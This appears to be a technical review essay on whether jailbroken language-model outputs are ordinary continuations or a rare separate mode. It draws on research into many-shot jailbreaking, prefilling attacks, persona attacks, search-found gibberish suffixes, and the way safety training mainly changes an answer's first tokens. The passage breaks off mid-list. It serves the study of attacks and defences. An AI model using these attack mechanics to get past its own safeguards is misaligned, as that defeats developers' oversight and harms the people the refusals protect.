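# Are Jailbroken Outputs Typical of a Language Model, or a Rare and Separate Kind of Behaviour?

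## What does it mean to call a model's output typical?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers turn such programs into assistants by training them to answer questions and to refuse requests for help with, say, fraud or malware. People have found many ways to reword a forbidden request, or surround it with other text, so that the assistant answers it. This is called a jailbreak. The answer may be what the model would normally write in that context, in which case the attack only changed the context. Or it may be a rare and separate kind of output, elicited from a model that almost never behaves that way. Experiments can settle some of this disagreement, but much of it arises because people use the words "typical" and "mode" to mean several different things.

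### How a model turns probabilities into an answer

The pieces of text are tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. The context is everything the model conditions on when it produces the next token: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's text, and whatever the model has already written of its answer. A whole answer y in context x has a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

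p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The formula that converts a model's internal scores into probabilities never yields exactly zero, so every string of tokens has some probability in every context, including every possible harmful answer. It is therefore more useful to ask how probable a harmful answer is, and in which contexts, than whether the model can produce it.

The model only produces probabilities for the next token. Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that choosing a token is a separate decision with its own rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, which gives one fixed answer per prompt. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.45 comes up in 45% of draws. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts the probabilities before the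 draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. As T falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and as T rises, the probabilities become more equal. Some systems also let the user fix the first words of the answer and have the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. This is another way of changing the context, because the context includes the answer so far.

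Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces the base model, which continues any document plausibly. Further training produces the aligned model, which acts as a helpful assistant and refuses harmful requests. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes how even a base model can serve as an assistant of sorts if developers show it a transcript of helpful conversations, because a helpful reply is then the most probable continuation.

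### Attack prompts, judges and success rates

A plain request is a harmful request made with no attempt to get around the model's refusal. An attack prompt is the same request after someone has changed its wording or context so that the model answers it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formally define a jailbreak as a transformation of one prompt into another, but also count attacks that leave the user's words alone and change the system prompt or sampling settings.

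A classifier or another language model usually then judges whether the answer is harmful, and it sometimes makes mistakes. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge against a human on 200 answers, and the two agreed on 91.6%. That level of agreement is good enough when most answers are harmful, but it is much less reassuring when the true rate is one in a thousand, because a few false alarms per thousand answers would outnumber the real cases.

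With a judge in hand, one can define the harm probability of a prompt as the probability that a single sampled answer to it is harmful. Formally it is a sum over every answer the judge would call harmful:

H(x) = Σ p(y | x), over all y that the judge marks as harmful

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it "elicitation probability". *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses "harmful reachability" for a version limited to a fixed number of tokens.

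Most published work instead reports the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one judged answer is harmful, under a stated number of tries. This rate depends heavily on the number of tries, because a prompt with harm probability p gives at least one harmful answer in k independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.001, a thousand tries produce at least one harmful answer 63% of the time, so a model that refuses 999 times out of 1,000 can have an attack success rate of 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that rates from different sampling schemes estimate different quantities, and that ranking models or attacks by these rates is often invalid.

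### The most probable string and the most probable kind of answer

A language model's mode, in the statistical sense, is the single most probable string in a given context. This string usually doesn't show what the model is like. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely single sequence of tosses is all heads. Yet almost every real run of many tosses contains about 70% heads, because there are so many such sequences, even though each is less likely than the all-heads run. Information theorists call these sequences the typical set.

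Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, made the corresponding argument about machine translation. Earlier researchers had found that a translation system's most probable output was often an empty string, and had blamed the model. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per sentence and found that, on held-out text, the samples together covered on average only 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability, depending on the language pair. The most probable translation had so little probability that they considered it essentially arbitrary, while the samples matched the statistics of human translations reasonably well. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) later qualified this by finding that the most probable string of a fixed and sufficient length tends to be fluent. The most probable output may therefore be good text, but it can still be a poor guide to what the model usually writes.

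Aligned models concentrate their probability far more than translation systems do, above all at the start of an answer. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of choices for the next token and found that alignment could cut it from about 12 to 1.2 in the opening positions. They tested ordinary tasks such as exam questions and story writing, not refusals, but the result makes it plausible that one stock refusal could hold a large share of the total probability.

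Suppose that in some context a single refusal string has probability 0.30 and all other refusals together have 0.10. The rest is split among 12,000 harmful answers, each with probability 0.00005. The most probable string is a refusal, which is 6,000 times as likely as any single harmful answer. But the harmful answers have a total probability of 0.60, so 60% of samples are harmful. Though both have calculated correctly, someone who compares single strings will call harmful output very rare in this context, while someone who draws samples will call it the usual result.

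The cause is surface form competition, which Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings of one meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", split that meaning's probability between them. Refusals tend to be short and formulaic, whereas a page of instructions can be worded in thousands of ways, so comparing the probabilities of single strings is biased towards the refusal. The probability of one specific harmful output can be computed in a single pass through the model, but Jones and colleagues warn that it may not reflect how likely the model is to say something useful to an attacker.

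Greedy decoding does not solve the problem, since it maximises token by token and can miss the most probable string altogether. In the example, suppose all refusals begin with the same word. If all the harmful answers also share an opening word, that word has probability 0.60 against 0.40 for the refusals' word, so greedy decoding starts a harmful answer. If the harmful answers instead have twenty different opening words, each with probability 0.03, greedy decoding produces a refusal. The harm probability is 60% in both cases. Temperature also affects the result. With twenty harmful openings, and assuming that the opening determines which kind of answer follows, halving the temperature cuts the harm probability to about 10% and doubling it raises it to about 85%. A harm probability therefore depends on the model, the context and the sampling setting. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives a real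 example, an attack prompt picked to make the point, whose greedy answer is safe while some of its sampled answers are harmful.

### "Mode" as a way of behaving

"Mode" also has the everyday meaning of a distinct way of operating, as in a camera's night mode. Lu and colleagues use it this way when they write of a model's "default Assistant mode". They had three open models play 275 characters and recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. One direction in those activations separated the default assistant from the other characters, and they named it the Assistant Axis.

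A mode in this sense is defined by how the model produces an answer, not by how probable the answer is. A model could be in a very unusual internal state in which harmful answers are nearly certain, or it could be in its usual state and produce a one-in-a-thousand harmful answer by chance. The claim that jailbroken answers "are not the mode" is about the probabilities of strings, while the claim that they "come from another mode" is about the process inside the model, so evidence for one does not settle the other.

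### Typical of what?

Even after settling on harm probability as the thing to measure, one has to say in which contexts. Disputes about jailbreaks tend to run three quantities together:

- the harm probability on the plain request;
- the harm probability on the attack prompt;
- the harm probability averaged over all the prompts a model meets in use, each weighted by how often it occurs.

Some invented numbers show how much these can differ. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is 0.002 on plain harmful requests and 0.60 on attack prompts. Suppose also that a million prompts include 1,000 plain harmful requests and 100 attacks, and that the risk of harm from the rest is negligible. The plain requests then produce about 2 harmful answers and the attacks about 60, for a total of about 62 in a million. Harmful answers are typical of this model under attack, but highly untypical on plain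 harmful requests and in everyday traffic. If the same model were deployed in a service used mostly by attackers, its average rate of harmful answers would rise.

Real gaps can be just as wide. Kapoor and colleagues tested four small open models that gave no harmful greedy answer to any of 100 plain requests. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability of harm was 0.004 on the plain requests and 0.907 under the most effective of 18 attack templates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding estimates were 0.002 and 0.144, so harmful continuations remained a minority even under the most effective attack. The estimates are based on only the two most likely tokens at each of the first eight steps, so they measure how answers begin more than how they turn out.

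The KL divergence is a standard measure of the distance between two such situations. For probability distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all outcomes of P × log(P/Q). It is zero when P and Q are equal, and it can change when they are swapped. If we count only "harmful" and "not harmful" outputs in the invented example, the divergence is 3.06 (in natural logarithms) when P is the attack distribution and Q is the plain one, and 0.90 when they are swapped. The first figure is larger because it gives heavy weight to harmful outputs, which were almost absent before the attack. Researchers also use the KL divergence to compare a base model with its aligned version in the same context.

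### Two readings and what they predict

One view, which may be called the continuation reading, is that an attack prompt is a context like any other and a harmful answer is the model's ordinary output there. The mathematics supports this reading, because a model only defines p(y | x), the probability of an output given a context, and an attack that works on most tries has by definition made harmful answers probable. The separate-mode reading holds that the attack drives the model into a way of operating that it hardly ever enters. Its best argument is that attackers search through many contexts for the few that produce forbidden behaviour, so the harmful answers are typical only in the weak sense of being probable in a context that no ordinary user would ever create.

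The continuation reading predicts that, on a working attack prompt, harmful answers are together more probable than refusals and no less probable, token by token, than the model's ordinary answers. A strict version of the separate-mode reading predicts that harmful answers remain improbable even on such prompts, and that attackers find them by trying repeatedly. In a milder version, harmful answers are probable on these prompts, but the prompts themselves are rare. Measurements made only on attack prompts cannot refute this version, because they do not show how rare those prompts are.

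Repeated sampling tests the strict version more directly. If harmful answers are the ordinary continuation, most samples from a working attack prompt should be harmful and similar in substance. Similar answers should also appear occasionally when the model is given the plain request. If the attack triggers a separate mode, its answers may differ in kind from those the plain request occasionally produces. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten et al., 2025) found that optimising an attack mainly suppressed refusals and hardly changed how harmful the remaining answers were. This suggests that the attack shifts probability between kinds of answer the model already gave, though a switch between two modes could produce the same result.

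The readings also imply different output quality. An ordinary continuation should be about as competent as the model's answers to harmless questions of similar difficulty, while output from a rarely used mode might well be muddled, out of character or wrong. Many attack prompts demand odd formats or role-play, which could worsen answers to harmless questions too, so a fair test has to ask the harmless questions with the same formats and role-play.

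If the continuation reading is right, the model's usual internal machinery should write the answer while the refusal gate, the mechanism that turns a request recognised as harmful into a refusal, fails to act. If the separate-mode reading is right, the model should be in an internal state that differs measurably from its everyday one and correlates with harm. The best support so far for the separate-mode reading comes from Lu and colleagues. The three models they tested gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of plain questions and to 65.3% to 88.5% when an attack assigned them a suitable character. Pushing the activations back towards the assistant end of the axis lowered the rate under attack. But these attacks work by changing the character, which is what the axis measures, so the result may not hold for other kinds of attack. Distance from the assistant was also only moderately correlated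 with harm. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

A single attack can fit both readings. Some attacks append a string of near-gibberish found by computer search. Marks and colleagues doubt that these strings work by giving the assistant a reason to comply, and suspect that they exploit something like a bug. But the search they discuss aims only to make the answer begin compliantly, and they argue that after such a beginning the model would predict a compliant continuation anyway.

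## Why might a harmful answer be the most probable continuation of an attack prompt?

The argument has two steps. First, safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but doesn't remove them from the model. Second, a suitable context can raise their combined probability above that of refusals. Both steps can be stated mathematically, so readers can see what each assumes and compare the predicted curves with measured ones.

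### Safety training as a discount

The usual method of safety training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to turn their preferences into a numerical reward r, and the developer adjusts the language model so that it earns a high reward on average. If the developer did nothing else, the best possible result would be a model that always gives the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Developers avoid it by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the base model or a lightly tuned version of it. The quantity to maximise becomes

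average reward − λ × KL(new model, starting model)

where λ sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure. (Most papers write β for λ, but β has another meaning further on.) If p₀ is the starting model, the distribution that maximises this quantity is

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates it. Solve the formula for r and put the result into the quantity to maximise. The terms in p₀ cancel, leaving λ log Z(x) − λ × KL(new model, p*). Training cannot change the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, when the new model equals p*. Korbak and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

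Suppose that on some harmful request the starting model gives a competent harmful answer 63% of the time, gives a muddled one 7% of the time, and declines the other 30%, and that declining earns 10λ more reward than either kind of harmful answer. Training then multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so the probability of one falls from 70% to about 1 in 9,400. Competent harmful answers are still nine times as common as muddled ones, because training reduced both by the same factor. If the formula is right, training makes the starting model's harmful answers rarer but keeps their relative proportions.

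How much that matters depends on the size of the discount. With a reward gap of 50λ, the same calculation gives one harmful answer in about 2 × 10²¹, which nobody would see by sampling. The goal can also be to delete some outputs entirely. Korbak and colleagues describe a target that gives probability zero to every string containing a curse word and leaves all other strings in their original proportions. Discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again can approximate this target, but it filters the model's outputs without changing the model.

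The formula is also an idealisation, because it describes the end point of training and real training stops earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. The formula holds separately for each prompt x. A developer can reward refusals only on the prompts used in training, and the formula does not determine how large the discount will be on a prompt unlike any of them.

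In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue that harmful answers remain available because training penalises a model for moving away from the starting model's answers. For harmful prompts only, they changed the penalty to measure distance from the answers the starting model gives when the prompt also includes a reminder to be ethical. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0%, and the rate on plain requests fell from 27.5% to 23.5%. The penalty therefore seems to explain only a modest part of the problem, though the starting model may well have given some harmful answers even with the reminder.

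### Context as evidence

The second step treats the prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is in the middle of. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, assumes that every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some trait, such as politeness. The average score of the model's next sentence measures how well it behaves. Three numbers describe the mixture:

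- α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt.
- β is a lower bound on how distinguishable the two parts remain. When P₋ writes the text, the expected KL divergence between the two parts' next sentences stays above β, however long the text gets.
- γ is a negative number that the average score of P₋ never exceeds, whatever the prompt.

The main theorem is that if α is above zero, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

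The reason is simple. The probability of a next sentence after prompt s is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of s. If we write out both using the mixture, the result is again a mixture of the two parts, but with new weights. The ratio of those weights is

odds of P₋ after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

So a prompt that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊ shifts the model towards P₋. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each term is the evidence from one sentence. Evidence is measured in nats, and a sentence adds one nat if it is e (about 2.7) times as probable under P₋ as under P₊.

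Suppose α is one in a million and every sentence of the prompt carries one nat of evidence. The log-odds start at −13.8 and rise by one per sentence:

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of P₋ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 19 | 99.4% |

The prompt seems to have no effect for most of its length, and then within a few sentences the model goes from nearly always behaving well to nearly always behaving badly. If P₋ mostly gives harmful answers, they are now the usual output in this context, even if the most probable single string is still a stock refusal. Further safety training helps less than one might hope, because the prompt length required depends on the logarithm of α, so making α a thousand times smaller adds only about seven sentences.

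Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. A system prompt that sets a good example lengthens the required attack in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals add weight to P₊, so the attacker has to outweigh them too. Drawing n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β sentences to the required attack.

### What the theorem takes for granted

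We can split any distribution in two, for instance by separating texts that contain something harmful from those that don't. The equation for P is therefore true of every model, and we can't learn from it how a model works. The theorem depends on the assumptions that P₋ stays bad after every prompt and that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text gets. The proof still works if the divergence between the parts shrinks with length, provided it shrinks slowly enough. Either assumption might fail for a particular model and behaviour, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

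Wolf and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell good statements from bad ones using a Llama model's internal activations, with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 traits. This is some evidence of a real division inside models, but a model can represent a difference between two kinds of text without being a mixture of two writers.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, came closer to testing the mixture itself. They recorded the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes text and images, as it answered in different contexts, and then tried grouping those states into one to four bell-shaped clusters. Two clusters fitted best after a correction for complexity. But two clusters might appear however the model produced its answers, because refusals and compliant answers are very different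 texts and the contexts were designed to vary in how strongly they encouraged compliance.

If the two parts do exist, the continuation reading is no longer the only one the argument supports. Zhang and colleagues call the parts a safe and a harmful "mode", and describe an attack as changing which one is active.

Proving that an attack prompt exists also does not show how rare such prompts are. Wolf and colleagues answer this in part by proving that most sufficiently long texts drawn from P₋ will work. With the values they estimated for one trait, about five sentences would be enough for 90% of such texts. For text drawn from P₊, the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) averages at most 1, so the chance that it reaches a million is at most one in a million. If α is one in a million, well-behaved text therefore has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching even odds by accident. Real users do not write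 like P₊, so this is not an estimate of everyday risk. But it shows how attack prompts could be very rare in ordinary use and still easy to produce for anyone with a source of ill-behaved text, which is the claim of the milder separate-mode reading.

*Mission Impossible* reaches a similar conclusion without splitting the model. Su and colleagues divide a prompt into a concept, which is its subject matter, and a query, which is the wording around it. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, that safety training leaves the harmful ones possible, and that an attacker who changes only the query can shift the model's distribution over answers by up to some distance ε. They then picture every possible distribution over n answers as a point in a geometric figure. The harmful zone contains the points where harmful answers have a total probability of at least p, a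 small threshold. Since there are far more ways to write out a harmful answer than to refuse, this zone takes up most of the figure. The attacker succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* grows with both ε and the proportion of possible answers that are harmful. The factor γₛ measures how densely trained models cluster in the part of the safe zone that the attacker cannot reach, compared with points spread evenly over the figure.

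This is the weaker of the two results. Safety training is meant to produce that clustering, and a model that nearly always refuses occupies a tiny corner of the figure. If γₛ is large enough, the bound drops below zero and gives no information. The theorem also assumes that a change of wording can move the distribution by ε, which is what most needs explaining.

### A test on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Nobody can extract P₋ from a model, so they made a substitute by fine-tuning a copy on statements that express the bad side of a trait. The traits in the main tests were agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They used the fine-tuned copy to generate ten prompts of at least ten sentences each. After each sentence of a prompt, they drew 32 answers from the original chat model and classified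 each answer by hand from its first sentence alone.

The chat model behaved well after one sentence but badly after about three. This roughly matched the prediction from the KL divergence between the chat model and the altered copy, which shrank as the prompt grew. Adding the default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Across the traits, estimates of log 1/α ranged from 18 to 30, which means an initial weight between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹³, and estimates of β ranged from 5 to 20 nats per sentence. The base model gave bad answers after a single sentence, but its β was only 1 to 2. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that safety training may have made the bad behaviour less likely at the outset but easier to single out with a prompt.

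The test shows that ill-behaved text can lead a chat model to behave badly too, at about the predicted rate. It does not show that the altered copy resembles anything inside the original. The main tests also did not involve requests for dangerous help, and disagreeable remarks may be much easier to get from a model than instructions for a crime.

A bigger gap in the theory is that it doesn't account for how chat models mark who is speaking. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) explains that developers train these models on transcripts in which special tokens separate the system prompt, the user's text and the assistant's replies. The user's text may be rude or harmful, but the assistant's replies are meant to stay within the rules. In such transcripts, a harmful sentence from the user is therefore little evidence that the assistant will be harmful too. Wolf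 and colleagues report in their appendix that their attack worked on the Llama 2 chat model when they joined the bad statements with the model's own turn markers. It failed when they used ordinary punctuation and line breaks, and they used that version where they needed a well-behaved model for comparison.

One can defend the theory by counting the markers as part of the prompt, so they contribute to the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) like any other text. But then the evidence in a sentence depends on who appears to have said it, and an estimate of β from one format may be badly wrong for another.

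### Counting the evidence

Many-shot prompting gives a cleaner test because the evidence is easy to count. The prompt contains a series of exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by the attacker's actual request. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tried this on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On the tasks they gave Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. They also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, which falls as the answers become more probable.

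In a two-part mixture where each example provides the same amount of evidence, the negative log-likelihood should fall by the same amount with each example until P₋ takes over, then level off quickly. With α at one in a million and one nat of evidence per example, it would be 13.8 nats above its final level with no examples, 3.8 above after ten and almost at that level after 19. Anil and colleagues instead found a power law, in which each doubling of the number of examples cuts the negative log-likelihood by the same proportion. Each further example therefore has a smaller effect, and the curve has no sudden bend. The negative log-likelihood does fall with more examples, as the theory predicts, but the shape of the curve does not fit the theory's simplest version.

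A power law could still come from a mixture, because averaging can hide the shape of individual curves. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) showed this for repeated attempts at the same problem. The negative log success rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, but the negative log of the average success rate followed a power law because a few problems were very hard. The same might happen when researchers average over harmful requests that need different amounts of evidence, although that result does not cover examples placed in a prompt.

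Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a formula derived from Bayes' rule with a power law and a logistic curve. The formula has a prior for each behaviour and a learned rate at which examples count as evidence. They fitted all three to results from seven Gemma and Llama models on reasoning questions, personality tests and many-shot attacks. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for the logistic curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They concluded that the results are compatible with a Bayesian account but do not establish it.

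Their fits also give evidence about what safety training does. In Llama 3.1 8B, the aligned version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour than the base model, but enough examples raised unsafe behaviour to the same high level in both, as the discount formula predicts. Results from small models trained from scratch were more mixed. A small amount of ordinary fine-tuning towards one behaviour mostly shifted the priors. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also changed what the model had learned about each behaviour, including the favoured one. The Bayesian formula and its rivals all fitted worse as preference optimisation went on.

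Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary of the study by Anil and colleagues, reports that harmless tasks follow similar power laws. This is good evidence for the continuation reading, because it suggests that the model learns to give harmful answers from examples the same way it learns anything else. *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) found the same falling curve with diminishing returns in Italian, in every model it tested.

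More recent models still show the effect. Zhang and colleagues tested seven systems, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, with up to twelve examples, and success rates rose with every increase. Converting the rates for GPT-5.4 under attacks that combined text and images to log-odds shows how much each example contributed:

| Harmful examples | Attack success rate | Log-odds | Rise per added example |
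|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | −1.32 | |
| 4 | 38.2% | −0.48 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 48.4% | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 53.4% | +0.14 | 0.05 |

The last column halves at each step. It would be constant if every example carried the same evidence and each success rate equalled the weight of P₋. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by assuming that similar examples partly repeat one another, and they found that the same number of examples worked better when they covered more kinds of harm. But the rates are averages over many requests, and a mix of easy and hard requests would also flatten the curve, as would a harmful part that still refused some requests.

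Harmless examples had the opposite effect, as the theory predicts. With eight harmful examples, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 was 48.4%. With two harmful and six harmless examples it was 17.1%, slightly lower than with no examples.

The effect of training on these curves is less settled. Schaeffer, who co-wrote the study by Anil and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning raised the number of examples an attack needed but left the scaling law the same. In terms of the mixture, α fell and β did not change. Ackerman and Panickssery replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, but found that fine-tuning flattened the curve, in some cases completely. They trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, some of them many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. This almost eliminated successful attacks at the greatest length they tested, 48 examples for most of their datasets. For one dataset,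 they still projected that attacks would begin to work at roughly 256 examples.

They also found that if the service stripped out the real speaker markers and the attacker had to use imitations, full-length attacks stopped working on three of the four datasets, even without fine-tuning. The evidence in an example therefore depends on the apparent speaker and the model's training as well as on its text. If a developer brought β close to zero, the prompt length in Wolf and colleagues' theorem would grow towards infinity, even with α unchanged.

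### Attacks that carry no readable evidence

The account works best for prompts that look like the start of a harmful text. It works less well for the near-gibberish strings that a computer search can find, which Marks and colleagues suspected of exploiting something like a bug. It is hard to see how such a string could be evidence about who is writing. Both P₋ and P₊ would presumably assign it a very low probability, and the odds depend on the ratio of these two tiny numbers, which nobody has a good way to estimate. Saying afterwards that a successful string must have had a high ratio explains nothing unless someone measures the ratio independently.

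*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) avoids this difficulty because its explanation does not treat the prompt as evidence about a writer. It describes two ways in which safety training fails. In the first, competing objectives, developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict so that refusing would break an innocent-looking instruction. In the second, mismatched generalisation, pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model may understand a request in an unusual form that its safety training never covered.

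In the discount formula, competing objectives shrink the reward gap between refusing and complying, while mismatched generalisation means that the model never learned to apply the discount to this sort of prompt. In the numerical example above, if the gap drops from 10λ to zero, the harm probability rises from 1 in 9,400 back to 70%, even without evidence that anyone ill-behaved is writing.

Both accounts hold that a harmful answer is the probable output on a working attack prompt, but they differ on why. If the model treats context as evidence, the probability of a harmful answer should rise as relevant text accumulates, as it does in many-shot prompting. If safety training does not generalise to some prompts, a short, meaningless change to a prompt could be enough to produce a harmful answer, so this account better explains why gibberish strings work.

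## Does safety training change the whole answer or only its opening?

The discount formula assigns one probability to a whole answer, but a model writes token by token, so the same discount could come from small changes to hundreds of tokens or from one large change to the first. In the chat models of 2023 and early 2024, most of the discount came from the opening tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. If they are right, a model that gets past its first few words will continue much as the base model would.

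### Comparing two models along one answer

To find out where training changed a model, take a harmful request and a harmful answer that someone has already written. At each position k, give the aligned model and the base model the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and measure how far apart their predictions for the next token are:

D(k) = KL(aligned model's next-token probabilities, base model's next-token probabilities)

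Both models only assign probabilities to the tokens of a fixed text, so the method works even for an answer that the aligned model would almost never produce.

Suppose the base model starts a compliant answer 70% of the time and a refusal 30% of the time, while the aligned model starts a compliant answer 0.1% of the time and a refusal 99.9%. If we count only these two outcomes, the divergence at the first token is 1.20. Suppose also that ten tokens into the harmful answer, the base model gives the next word a probability of 0.50 and the aligned model gives it 0.52. The divergence there is only 0.0008. The change to the first token makes the harmful answer 700 times less likely to start, but once it has started, the rest is almost as probable as before.

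Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models that each have a base and a chat version. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a public test set that covers 11 kinds of harm. On these answers, the base and chat versions of both models diverged much more over the first few tokens than later on. The chat models' own refusals also had stock openings, with 96.1% of Llama's beginning with "I cannot" or "I apologize" and 96.7% of Gemma's with "I am unable".

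Their description of safety training as spending most of its KL "budget" on the opening can mislead. The penalty in the discount formula averages over answers that the new model writes itself, and an aligned model writes almost no harmful ones. Changing the model's predictions deep inside a harmful answer would therefore have added almost nothing to the penalty. It would also have added almost nothing to the reward, so little in training favoured it.

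### What happens when someone else supplies the first words

The divergence shows where the two models differ, but not whether an answer's opening determines the rest. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling the base models' answers with a refusal phrase. Without the prefill, the base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the HEx-PHI requests. With "I apologize, but I cannot" as the opening, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Shorter phrases reduced the rates less, and with "I apologize" alone they were about 14% in both models.

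These base models had no safety training, so they must have learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining usually goes on to decline. The experiment shows that developers can therefore get most of the benefit of safety training just by making a few opening words very likely, and the measurements of divergence suggest that safety training did work this way.

As Qi and colleagues supplied more of a harmful opening, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Llama's rate levelled off at about 57%, below the base model's 68.6% with no opening supplied, so the chat model kept some resistance. The gap would probably be larger if both models were given the harmful opening, because it would presumably raise the base model's rate too.

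Better evidence comes from attempts to undo the safety training. After only six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples, the Llama chat model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again at the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues then repeated the attack with a rule that limited changes strongly at the first five tokens and weakly at the rest. This preserved most of the model's refusals, with a harmful-answer rate of 4.6% after the full training run, compared with 88.9% without the rule.

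These results are good evidence for the continuation reading. Once a harmful answer has begun, more harmful text is often the aligned model's most likely continuation, as it would be for the base model. The results also support Marks and colleagues' suggestion that a near-gibberish attack string need only produce a compliant opening, because the model's tendency to continue the text so far can produce the rest of the answer.

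But these experiments don't rule out the milder separate-mode reading, because ordinary users don't create harmful openings and many services don't let users write any part of the model's answer.

### Why the change stops so early

Part of the reason is that training rarely covers the middle of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example refusals refuse at once, since it would be strange to write half a page of harmful instructions and then decline. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes itself, so once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, training has almost no chance to penalise what would have followed a different opening.

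Suppose that midway through a harmful answer, the starting model breaks off and refuses 1% of the time, and that breaking off earns 10λ more reward than carrying on. The discount formula then multiplies the odds of breaking off by about 22,000, so a fully trained model should break off 99.6% of the time. The Llama chat model did so much less often, so its training had evidently stopped far short of the formula's end point in contexts that rarely came up during training.

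This explanation is weaker for direct preference optimisation, where one answer in each training pair may be a complete harmful text. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a cause that would apply here too, autoregressive consistency, which is a model's tendency to continue a text along the path it is already on. Their formal definition is strict, requiring that for any small number ε there is a position in the text after which the base model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

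Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Training adjusts a model's parameters in proportion to a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would improve the result. If a token already has probability p, raising its internal score slightly improves its log-probability by only 1 − p times as much. At p = 0.99 there is almost nothing left to gain.
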